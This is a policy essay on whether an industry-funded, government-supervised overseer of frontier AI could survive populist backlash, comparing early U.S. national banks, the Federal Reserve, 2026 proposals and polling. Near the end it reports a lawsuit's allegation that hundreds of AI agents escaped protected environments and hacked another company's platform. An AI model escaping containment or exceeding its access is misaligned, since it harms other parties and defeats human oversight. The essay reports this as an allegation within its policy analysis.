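# Can a public-private body overseeing frontier AI survive populist backlash?

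## What a public-private overseer is, and how one can be lost

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in 2026 the United States began to debate who should check their work. One idea that has quickly gained support is a partly public and partly private body that the industry would fund and a federal agency would supervise. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that a plan of this kind had reached the White House by July.

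The United States has combined public tasks with private money before, most visibly in banking. Congress created a national bank of mixed ownership in 1791 and another in 1816, and neither kept its federal charter for more than twenty years. The Federal Reserve, which Congress founded in 1913, also combines public and private parts, and it has so far survived attacks. These histories are relevant to whether an AI overseer could last and what would make its survival worthwhile.

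### The basic terms

Nobody has settled which models count as frontier AI. Thomas would include any model whose training took 10²⁶ or more floating point operations (the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer). Only a handful of models on the market had passed that threshold by July 2026. Thomas concedes that it measures the scale of training and indicates little about what a model can do, and would let the supervising agency replace it with a test of capability. A presidential order of June 2026 leaves the question open. The law firm Alston & Bird, in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, expects a classified benchmarking process to determine which systems count. The choice is also political, because under Thomas's scheme the same threshold determines which firms must obey the rules and which firms vote on them. Established companies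 therefore have a motive to set it where it suits them.

A public-private body has a public task and some public authority, but its owners, members, funders or directors are at least partly private. The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) counts hundreds of such hybrids around the federal government, from the mortgage company Fannie Mae to foundations that raise money for parks. Congress likes them because they add no new "bureaucracy", can find revenue outside the federal budget, and can escape the ceilings on staff and pay that bind ordinary agencies. Escaping the pay ceilings matters a good deal in AI, where Thomas estimates that a strong engineer costs roughly $1 million a year. But the laws that free a hybrid from those ceilings also remove the usual means of holding it to account, so opponents can base much of their case on the same features that appealed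 to its designers. The Congressional Research Service also notes that hybrid status gives no protection from political pressure.

The public-private design now under discussion is the self-regulatory organization (SRO), a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government agency. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the SRO for American brokerage firms, which must join and fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises FINRA and can add to its rules or remove them. Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading, electric grid reliability and horse racing.

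Every public-private overseer has a charter, the law or founding document that creates it and sets its powers, its governance and how long it can operate. A recharter renews a charter that is about to expire. The statute creating an AI overseer would serve as its charter even if Congress didn't use the word, and whether the statute set an end date would affect every later fight over the overseer.

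### Four ways of losing an overseer

An overseer can be abolished, expire, be starved of resources or be captured. The distinction matters because opponents need quite different amounts of strength to bring about each outcome.

Abolition is the most overt way to lose the body, and probably the hardest. Both chambers of Congress have to pass a bill repealing the law that created it, and then the president has to sign the bill or Congress has to override a veto. A determined minority in the Senate can also hold up the bill. The body's defenders need to block repeal at only one of these stages. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), list these obstacles among the reasons American regulation tends to stay in place.

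If the body's charter has an expiry date, the same legislative hurdles that would protect it from repeal make it hard to renew. Its supporters must get a bill past every hurdle, while its opponents can block the bill or let the charter run out. Hill's *The First Bank of the United States* recounts that the Bank's renewal failed by one vote in each chamber in 1811. The Second Bank's renewal passed both houses in 1832 but was vetoed. Had both charters been permanent, opponents would have needed to pass a repeal, and it is far from clear that they had the votes.

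Starvation leaves the law in place but removes the money, staff or powers the body needs to carry it out. *Structural Deregulation*, by the legal scholars Jody Freeman and Sharon Jacobs, describes how presidents do this to agencies. Their methods include leaving posts empty, leaving an agency without permanent leaders, sidelining its experts, moving its resources elsewhere, overloading it with busywork and damaging its reputation. Presidents face far fewer obstacles to leaving posts empty than to repealing a rule, which generally requires them to follow a public procedure and defend the result in court. The damage also outlasts the administration, because a successor has to rebuild the institution before using it. Freeman and Jacobs find the practice under Nixon, Reagan and Donald Trump in his first term. *President Trump's Campaign of 'Structural Deregulation'* (2025) extends their analysis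 to the opening weeks of his second.

Private status would protect the body from some of these attacks. A president cannot freeze hiring at a nonprofit corporation funded by industry fees. But a mixed body is still vulnerable wherever it depends on the state. The Second Bank was also mostly private, and *The Bank War* (Wells 2023) describes how the Treasury secretary moved the government's deposits out of it in 1833, with more than two years left on its charter. In Thomas's design, no rule of the AI body would take effect until the supervising agency approved it, so an administration could halt the body's rulemaking by removing the agency's officials, without touching the body's own staff or budget.

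Capture is the least visible way to lose an overseer, because the body keeps its building, budget and legal powers. Carpenter and Moss, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, define it as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly turned away from the public interest and toward the industry's by the intent and action of the industry itself. By this definition, a regulator that goes easy on firms because it lacks engineers is failing but not captured. For a public-private body, the term should also cover an overseer that comes to serve the officials who control it, for instance by passing a favored company's model and holding up a rival's.

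### Survival in name only

The classic statement of why an industry might prefer capturing its regulator to abolishing it is a private letter from 1892. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, wrote to Charles Perkins, a railroad president, about the Interstate Commerce Commission, the young federal agency that supervised railroads. Olney advised against seeking repeal of the law that created it, and said the wise course was "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it." He argued that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision even though its supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected it to adopt the railroads' view as it aged and to shield them from harsher laws in the meantime.

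Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter records only what one man with a stake in the outcome expected to happen, although generations of scholars have quoted it as proof that the railroads controlled their regulator. Its reasoning holds up well, though. If a weak overseer protects an industry from a strong one, the industry has good reason to defend the weak one, and that defense may keep it in place for decades. An AI body that the leading laboratories warmly supported might therefore have an excellent chance of surviving while doing very little.

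This outcome is hard to distinguish from honest success. Carpenter and Moss discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi's observation that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to federal cotton dust standards once they had paid to comply. Viscusi inferred that the firms now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. That may be so, but Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the difficulty of passing any law, or broad public support would also leave a regulation undisturbed. The same is true of institutions, so an overseer's long life is weak evidence of either good work or capture.

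A better test needs a standard outside the body. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, admits that "the public interest" is hard to define and suggests using the goals Congress wrote into the statute. If a statute required an AI overseer only to promote safe innovation, later critics would have almost nothing to measure it by. Outsiders could see whether the overseer was drifting from its purpose if the statute listed the dangers it must test for and required it to publish how often it found them.

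### What makes a backlash populist

A backlash is populist because of what its leaders claim. *Populism in Europe* (Mudde, 2021) defines populism as the view that society is split into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and that politics should carry out the people's general will. Because the division is moral, even very rich politicians can lead populist movements. Populists can be on the left or the right, since they borrow the rest of their program from socialism, nativism or something else. Mudde sees the recent European wave as a reaction to decades in which mainstream politicians told voters that they had no control over one issue after another. His evidence is European, but he expects the argument to hold more widely. If it does, an expert body deliberately designed to be independent of elections is a natural target.

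None of this settles whether a given accusation is true. President Andrew Jackson vetoed the Second Bank's recharter in July 1832, warning of power in the hands of "a few men irresponsible to the people." Much of the record supports him. Wells describes a bank that, without meaningful oversight, made large loans to insiders and friends and nearly went bankrupt within two years of opening. Nicholas Biddle later ran it far more competently but still lent to friends while refusing people who were less friendly, as Hill reports in *The Second Bank of the United States*. Both accounts appear in publications of the Federal Reserve, which has little reason to favor a president who destroyed a central bank.

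Other parts of Jackson's case were weaker. He told Congress in 1829 that the Bank had failed to provide a sound and uniform currency, although its notes could by then be exchanged for gold at a fixed price. After the veto, his administration placed public money in state banks with friendly owners, which was close to the abuse it had complained of. Accusers can be self-interested and wrong on some points but still be right that nobody is overseeing the institution.

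In 2025 the Washington Examiner ran a case for abolishing FINRA, the model that AI reformers want to copy, and its fellow self-regulatory organizations. The piece described them as an "administrative state inside the administrative state", opaque private bodies wielding powers that belong to government. The Examiner later published *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026), which recalls that case but supports the design for AI. Readers of both pieces could fairly ask what would make the AI version less opaque. If its designers have no answer, insulating it from public anger would only protect that opacity.

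### The three institutions used as evidence

The First and Second Banks of the United States each had a twenty-year charter. Private investors held four-fifths of the shares in each Bank and the federal government held the rest, according to Hill on the First Bank and Economic Historian's *The Second Bank of the United States* on its successor. Congress copied the twenty-year term for the Federal Reserve's twelve regional Reserve Banks and later made their charters permanent, as Richardson, Park and colleagues explain in *McFadden Act of 1927*.

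| Institution | Dates | Term of life | Public and private parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Bank of the United States | 1791–1811 | 20 years, not renewed | Government held 20% of shares, private investors 80% |
| Second Bank of the United States | 1816–1836 | 20 years, not renewed | Same division of shares; the president appointed 5 of 25 directors |
| Federal Reserve | 1913 to the present | 20 years for the Reserve Banks; no end date since 1927 | Public board in Washington; regional Reserve Banks with commercial banks as members |

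The comparison with AI has serious limits. First, the Banks were businesses that took deposits, made loans and earned profits for their shareholders. They had no power to regulate other banks, although they could restrain a state bank by collecting its notes and presenting them for payment in gold or silver. An AI overseer would examine and certify models, and would not compete with the firms it judged.

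An AI overseer would have different opponents and supporters from the First and Second Banks of the United States. State banks opposed the First Bank partly because it competed with them for business. An AI overseer would not compete with developers, though small developers might come to believe it served the large ones. The Second Bank supplied about a fifth of the country's bank lending, so many people knew exactly what they would lose if it closed. A safety body's main benefit is preventing accidents, and it is hard to organize the people who would otherwise have been hurt. The Federal Reserve is a closer match because it supervises banks, but it also lends to them and manages the currency, and no proposal would give an AI overseer comparable influence over the economy.

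Three institutions from one country are also too few to establish a general rule, and they are not independent cases, since the people who designed and rechartered the Federal Reserve knew how the two Banks had ended. The Federal Reserve also differs from the Banks in so many ways that we cannot credit its survival to any one of them. Its survival was also partly luck. Richardson and colleagues observe that if Congress had waited until the Reserve Banks' charters were close to expiring, it would have debated renewal during the Great Depression and might not have renewed them.

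The cases can show how backlash against a public-private body works. In each, Congress gave a public task to a body with private participants, and opponents attacked it as the property of a privileged few. The records are good enough to trace who acted, which legal power they used and what the body had left to resist with. For example, the Treasury secretary could strip the Second Bank of its deposits because a clause in the Bank's charter let the secretary order them elsewhere. That one case is enough to show that such a clause is dangerous. Anyone drafting a statute for an AI overseer can check for a similar clause that lets a single official withdraw, without a vote, something the body needs to function.

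## The bodies proposed for frontier AI

In early December 2026 the United States still had no federal law creating an overseer for frontier AI. It had a voluntary testing arrangement, a voluntary accord with six companies and a small White House task force. There were also a growing number of proposals for an overseer. Many borrowed from FINRA, but they differed in how much authority they would give the government.

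### The June order

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages AI developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to a new model 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Officials can use the 30 days to look for national security risks, and Newsday reports that participation is voluntary. The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, with a first deadline of 60 days.

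Nothing in the order's framework authorizes a stronger system of mandatory licensing, permitting or preclearance for developing or releasing a model, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* explains. Officials who found a dangerous flaw during the 30 days could warn the developer and ask for a delay, but the order does not let them require one.

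Even this order was hard to get signed. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was going to sign a more ambitious version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Newsday reported that Trump himself worried the policy could dull America's technological edge. A draft order needs no hearings or votes, so one well-placed adviser can be enough to stop it.

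A signed order is only a little safer. In October 2023 President Biden signed an order telling the Commerce Department to collect reports on training runs and safety tests from the developers of the largest models. Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and a later president could end the June order just as quickly.

In 2026 the Commerce Department placed temporary restrictions on Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Developers don't need a license in advance, but a department may still step in. This uncertainty gives large companies a practical reason to want a settled overseer, in addition to whatever safety reasons they have and their interest in helping to write the rules.

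### The FINRA idea spreads

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each proposed a framework for overseeing frontier AI. Google's was called FARO. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body. The Treasury had a plan for a regulator similar to FINRA, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

One administrative case for choosing the SEC is that it has supervised FINRA and FINRA's predecessor for decades, so its staff know how to review a private body's rules and disciplinary decisions. They know much less about machine learning. Unless Congress paid for engineers at the SEC, the agency would depend on the AI body for most of the technical knowledge needed to judge that body's work.

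A bigger difficulty is that FINRA's power comes from the law that makes firms join, since a firm it expels can lose its business. An AI body with the same power would need a statute barring non-members and expelled members from releasing frontier models. But compulsory membership backed by expulsion is very close to a license, and the June order had just ruled out mandatory licensing. Anyone in the administration who wanted a FINRA for AI therefore had to either reverse a policy the president had recently signed or make membership voluntary. A voluntary body would have FINRA's committees and fees but not its power over members.

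### The companies go ahead without the government

On September 15 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to create the body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

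The companies had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays The Information's report that a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and that the plan for a supervised body stalled with it. Because at least part of the government had declined to provide that oversight, it would be unfair to describe the private version simply as an attempt to escape the government.

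The Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. These functions would be useful, since a shared format for incident reports, for example, would let one company learn from another's near miss. However, the companies have not said what the body could do to a member that ignored its standards, which is the first thing most people would want to know about a regulator.

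Without a supervising agency, such a body is on paper better protected from Washington than any statutory agency, because Congress has no charter to repeal and the president can't leave its board seats empty. Its main weakness is that members can leave. If one of three founders left, the other two would be accepting delays and costs that their rival had escaped, and they would have good reason to loosen the standards or leave as well. Even a threat to leave might weaken the body, since a member that expects a bad result can tell the others it will quit if the result is published.

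Antitrust law is another problem. Three competitors that agree on when a product is ready for sale risk a lawsuit, even if their motive is safety. Federal supervision gives FINRA some protection from such suits, and a purely private body would have less.

There was no public sign of a launch by early December. A slip into 2027 would still be within the companies' own timetable.

The electric grid offers a precedent for what might come next. American utilities set up a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after the Northeast blackout of 1965, and for more than three decades it wrote standards it could not enforce. The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people. In 2005 Congress made reliability standards mandatory, and the industry's organization became the enforcer under federal supervision. The Standards Authority could follow the same path, in which case its early work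 on testing would have been useful. But the grid got enforceable rules only after a second disaster, and it would be unwise to rely on that sequence for AI.

### The September accord

On September 29, five days after The Information's story, Trump hosted the heads of the major AI companies and published the administration's own arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name uses his preferred term for AI. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), an executive order issued the same day replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

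*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signers of the voluntary commitments as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Later statements name SpaceX, which xAI is now part of. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The commitments cover technical controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and review by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to turn them into binding regulation.

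The administration did not sound in a hurry to do so that day. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

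On October 4 Trump announced a four-member Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who has experience supervising FINRA from chairing the SEC between 2017 and 2020. The Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Groups that are only consulted, without a vote, can't stop a decision they dislike.

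The Force may also revive the FINRA idea. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that under the plan Clayton may permit industry leaders to establish an SRO for safety and security standards. Companies can already write standards together without permission, so it isn't obvious what Clayton's would add. It might give their body official standing and perhaps make an antitrust case against it less likely, but only a law could force Microsoft, Amazon or a new laboratory to join. And if an SRO's standing came from one official's permission, that official or a successor could presumably withdraw it. The Second Bank lost the government's deposits through a similar power.

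### What the companies must do by January

The accord had no dates until December 3, when the White House published deadlines after a meeting between the Force and the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

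Deadlines make a voluntary pledge easier to check. Anyone will be able to ask in January whether Meta or Nvidia has hired an auditor, and a company that hasn't will be expected to explain why. But most of these steps are preparatory, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet every deadline before any outsider had finished examining a single model.

Each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. One remedy is for a separate body to certify auditors, which is one of the Standards Authority's planned jobs. But the companies have to hire their auditors by the end of December, and the Standards Authority may not exist until sometime in 2027. The first auditors could therefore start work before there is anyone to certify them, and the new body may find it awkward to reject auditors that already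 have contracts.

### Plans that need a law

Three other plans start from legislation or public authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined the most forceful of them in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their offices. They would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The government could block training it considered too risky, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

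The power over training goes well beyond anything in the June order or the accord. Most oversight schemes focus on release, which made sense when a model did little before the public had it. Now a laboratory can first use a new model for months in its own research. A check at release would miss an accident or the theft of the model during that time, while evaluators inside the laboratory could at least see what was happening. But a government official would sometimes have to stop an expensive project over a danger that had not yet occurred, and the company would certainly complain, so an overseer with this power needs much stronger political protection than one that publishes standards.

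Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington, has called for a public-first framework. Judging by the label, the government would act first, whereas with the Standards Authority the industry starts and the government may follow. A public-first approach lets voters hold somebody responsible from the outset, but it also exposes the overseer to the methods Freeman and Jacobs describe for starving an agency of resources.

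In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed a voluntary system that would draw on private expertise. A legislature would authorize a government commission to license private certifying bodies. A developer that chose to be certified would have to meet its certifier's standards and undergo its audits. In return, the developer would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for harm) over what customers did with its models. The protection would not cover the developer's own recklessness or deceit.

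This is a clever way to get companies to join, because each would have something to lose by leaving. How much it would lose depends on the courts. A certificate is worth little if judges rarely hold developers liable for misuse by customers, and companies will not accept much inconvenience to get one. If judges often do, the protection becomes very valuable to companies, but it prevents people who have been hurt from suing when they otherwise could.

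Ball's scheme would also allow several certifiers to compete. Competition might make them faster and more inventive than a single regulator, but developers could shop for the easiest one. To guard against this, the commission could revoke the license of a certifier that neglected its duties. The safeguard would then depend on the commission, which would need enough engineers to recognize a bad audit and enough nerve to strip a trillion-dollar company of its certificate. Still, having several certifiers would make the system harder to destroy all at once, since the failure of one need not discredit the rest.

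### The terms side by side

The table compares the arrangements whose terms are clearest, including Thomas's design for an SRO. Dashes mark missing information.

| Arrangement | Legal basis | Who appoints the board | Who pays | Power to block a release | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Executive order | No board; federal agencies do the work | Federal agencies | None | Any president |
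| September accord | Voluntary pledge | Each company has its own board committee | Each company hires its own auditor | None | The White House; any company can drop out |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Private agreement | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Its member companies |
| Thomas's SRO | Statute, with a supervising agency | — | The industry | — | Congress; the agency could also stall its rules |
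| Amodei's plan | Statute | — | — | Government could block risky training | Congress |
| Ball's private certification | Statute, with licensed private certifiers | — | — | None; an uncertified company only forgoes liability protection | The legislature; the commission could revoke a certifier's license |

The only arrangements in place by December were those that needed no vote in Congress, which also makes them the easiest to end. Trump published the accord on a social network and could abandon it with another post there. A statute would be harder to undo but would take far longer to pass, and a backlash might come before it did.

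The blank cells also matter. Designers tend to put off deciding who appoints the board, which is a duller question than whether the government can halt a training run. Jackson's supporters did not need to understand banking to object that private shareholders chose most of the Second Bank's directors. If the Standards Authority opens with a board picked by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, its critics can make the same objection on the first day, however good its tests are.

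## Where public anger at AI comes from and what it demands

In late 2026, many people were willing to listen to an objection about who picks a board. Most Americans said in polls that AI was moving too fast and that the government was doing too little about it. On November 3, voters gave Democrats both houses of Congress. They also opposed data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, in local ballots across ten states. Public anger at AI has several causes, but an overseer for frontier AI could address only some of them.

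### What Americans told pollsters

Four polls from the weeks before the election give the clearest picture. The AP-NORC Center, a polling group at the University of Chicago, asked about the speed of AI development (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) asked whether the government was doing enough (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, asked whether people wanted more or less regulation (*More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A Harvard center and the Harris Poll asked voters about a government agency (reported by MediaPost, 2026, *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation*). Dashes mark missing information.

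| Poll | Date (2026) | Sample | Finding | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| USC, in Agsten and Bruine de Bruin | October | 2,980 adults | Government does too little to regulate AI | 76% | 86% | 68% |
| Navigator Research | October | — | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
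| Harvard and Harris, in MediaPost | Reported October 2 | Voters | Want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI | 74% | — | — |

Majorities of both parties want more control of AI, though support is stronger among Democrats. In the USC survey, 73% of daily AI users also thought the government was doing too little. These questions are imprecise because "more regulation" can mean almost anything. A parent worried about chatbots and a homeowner worried about the electric bill can give the same answer, and both may be unfamiliar with the term "frontier model".

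Support for a pause is much harder to establish. AP-NORC asked only about speed, and a person can think AI is moving too fast without wanting anyone to stop it. The closest evidence of support for a pause is a Bowling Green State University poll from October, in which 71% of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Under such a ban, companies could still train models in the data centers they already have.

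People who want regulation also have to trust somebody to do it. In the USC survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centers, and 59% felt the same about the national government. Because these figures are about data centers, they are only a rough guide to trust on model safety. AP-NORC asked about AI as a whole and found that 39% trusted neither political party to handle it well. Only 31% approved of how President Trump was dealing with it.

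Navigator Research asked people to pick the three entities they would most trust to regulate AI. Independent experts outside both government and industry came first with 48%. A new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration got 33%, AI companies got 21%, and 17% trusted none of the choices. This is awkward for anyone designing an SRO, which joins government to industry, because the most popular choice was experts outside both. It also suggests that support among the 74% who wanted a bipartisan agency may be less firm than it looks, since people often approve of an attractive idea when a pollster names it but prefer something else when they see a list.

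### What voters did

The data-center votes show that some of this feeling is strong enough to affect behavior. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counts 41 local measures on November 3, and the side opposed to development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures against data centers, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed construction. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposed review requirement.

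The 40-out-of-41 result overstates the national mood a little. Nine of the measures had no legal force, and Ohio alone held 21 of the contests. Places that vote on data centers also tend to be places already fighting about one. But the opposition clearly extends beyond them. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a May Gallup survey which found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data center in their own community. The opposition also comes from both parties. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the areas that voted for restrictions.

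It is less clear whether AI swayed votes for Congress. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told the same *Newsweek* panel that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. An NBC poll in October found 3% naming data centers as the country's most important issue. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results are compatible because a voter who names the cost of living as the top issue can also count data centers as a major factor, since they might raise the electric bill. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) makes this argument, although it also reports that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't.

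Campaign spending shows what politicians may now fear, though it is a poor guide to public opinion. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, dominated the spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, and its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on all sides spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage, using a different tracker, counts $72.3 million and finds that groups favoring safety or attacking the industry outspent the industry's supporters by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

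The AI groups' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an ally. Groups on both sides then grew cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

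In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. In South Carolina its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and beat her. The Democrats Public First backed won, but most of its Republicans lost. Two newer populist groups tried to make AI money a political liability, and all 11 candidates they targeted lost.

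The national swing toward Democrats would have produced most of this on its own. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Leading the Future's three losing candidates were Republicans, as were nearly all the populists' targets. One target, Jimmy Gomez, was a California Democrat, and his loss is harder to attribute to that swing. *Newsweek* rated lawmakers on their enthusiasm for AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost at the time of its count were "boosters". Republicans in Congress tend to support data centers anyway, so the finding would mean much more if *Newsweek* had compared the losers with Republicans who survived in equally close districts.

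### The grievances an overseer could and could not address

Jobs are one of the most widely shared worries. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said protecting American workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, told the *Newsweek* panel that young union members in Michigan feared for careers they had only just begun. He also admitted that policymakers did not yet have a robust set of answers. A frontier safety body would have even fewer answers. It could publish early measurements of what new models can do, which might give schools and unions some warning, but a model that passes every safety test can still replace bookkeepers, and a more reliable model would probably replace more of them.

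Electricity bills are even further from a safety body's work, because it has no say over the price of power. Voters who opposed data centers complained about power and water use, noise, land and pollution, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that Black environmental organizers had been fighting over these issues for years. Utility commissions, zoning boards and environmental agencies decide these matters. The safety body's leaders would be wise to explain that early, because a politician who promises that a new AI regulator will deal with "AI" in general is setting it up to disappoint people.

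The evidence on children is thinner. Navigator Research found that 35% of Americans put effects on society among their two greatest concerns, but that category combined fake content, dependence on AI and students failing to learn. Mothers were more anxious than hopeful, by 46% to 21%, but women in general gave almost the same answers (45% to 21%), and fathers were slightly more hopeful than men as a whole. Being a parent does not seem to explain much of the anxiety in that poll, though it may explain what some parents are anxious about. A safety body could test whether a frontier model encourages self-harm or gives sexual content to minors. But many of the harms to children depend on how companies design and sell a chatbot, and the chatbot may run on a model too small for the body to cover.

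Resentment of concentrated wealth is partly about money and partly about who decides. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a new group that Bores had founded. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Bores's group had an obvious interest in that answer, and the wording favored it. Still, the result fits the populist campaign groups' claim that the trouble with AI is who controls it. An overseer can't tax Anthropic's shareholders or break up Google, but it can give people outside the industry some real power over decisions that companies now make alone. If it seats company executives on its board instead, it will make resentment over control worse.

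Loss of control is the grievance that a frontier safety body is best suited to address, but people use the phrase in two ways. The voters Mamo met felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control." AI researchers use it for systems that act outside human control, such as by breaking out of a test environment. Testing and incident reports can reduce the danger researchers mean but may do little for the feeling Mamo described. Still, there is plenty of demand for such work. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. Among Navigator's respondents, 44% chose safety and security as a top concern, more than chose any other. That category covered everything from scams to AI threatening humanity, so nobody can tell how many had frontier models in mind.

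### Two opposite attacks

Some critics would say a public-private overseer is controlled by the AI laboratories, and their case begins with the laboratories' conduct. On November 12 the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to freeze the development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund is the lead plaintiff, and its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI did not discover this until days later. The complaint also quotes company executives' warnings about catastrophe and, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier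 AI* (2026), treats the attempt to build superintelligence as itself an unlawful business practice. No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November.

The lawsuit is against the companies, since there is no overseer to sue. But anyone could use its argument against the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. If OpenAI took days to notice that its agents had broken out, people will ask why they should rely on a body that OpenAI helped to found. The plaintiffs are also asking a court for a stronger remedy than most of the proposed overseers could order.

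A more surprising attack came six days later, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophic risk, organized a public statement that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company." The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers' main complaint is that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also pointed to the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, from signers ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to go faster. Anthropic is the large laboratory most closely associated with regulation, so if safety researchers distrust even Anthropic, they are unlikely to defend an oversight body that it helped to create.

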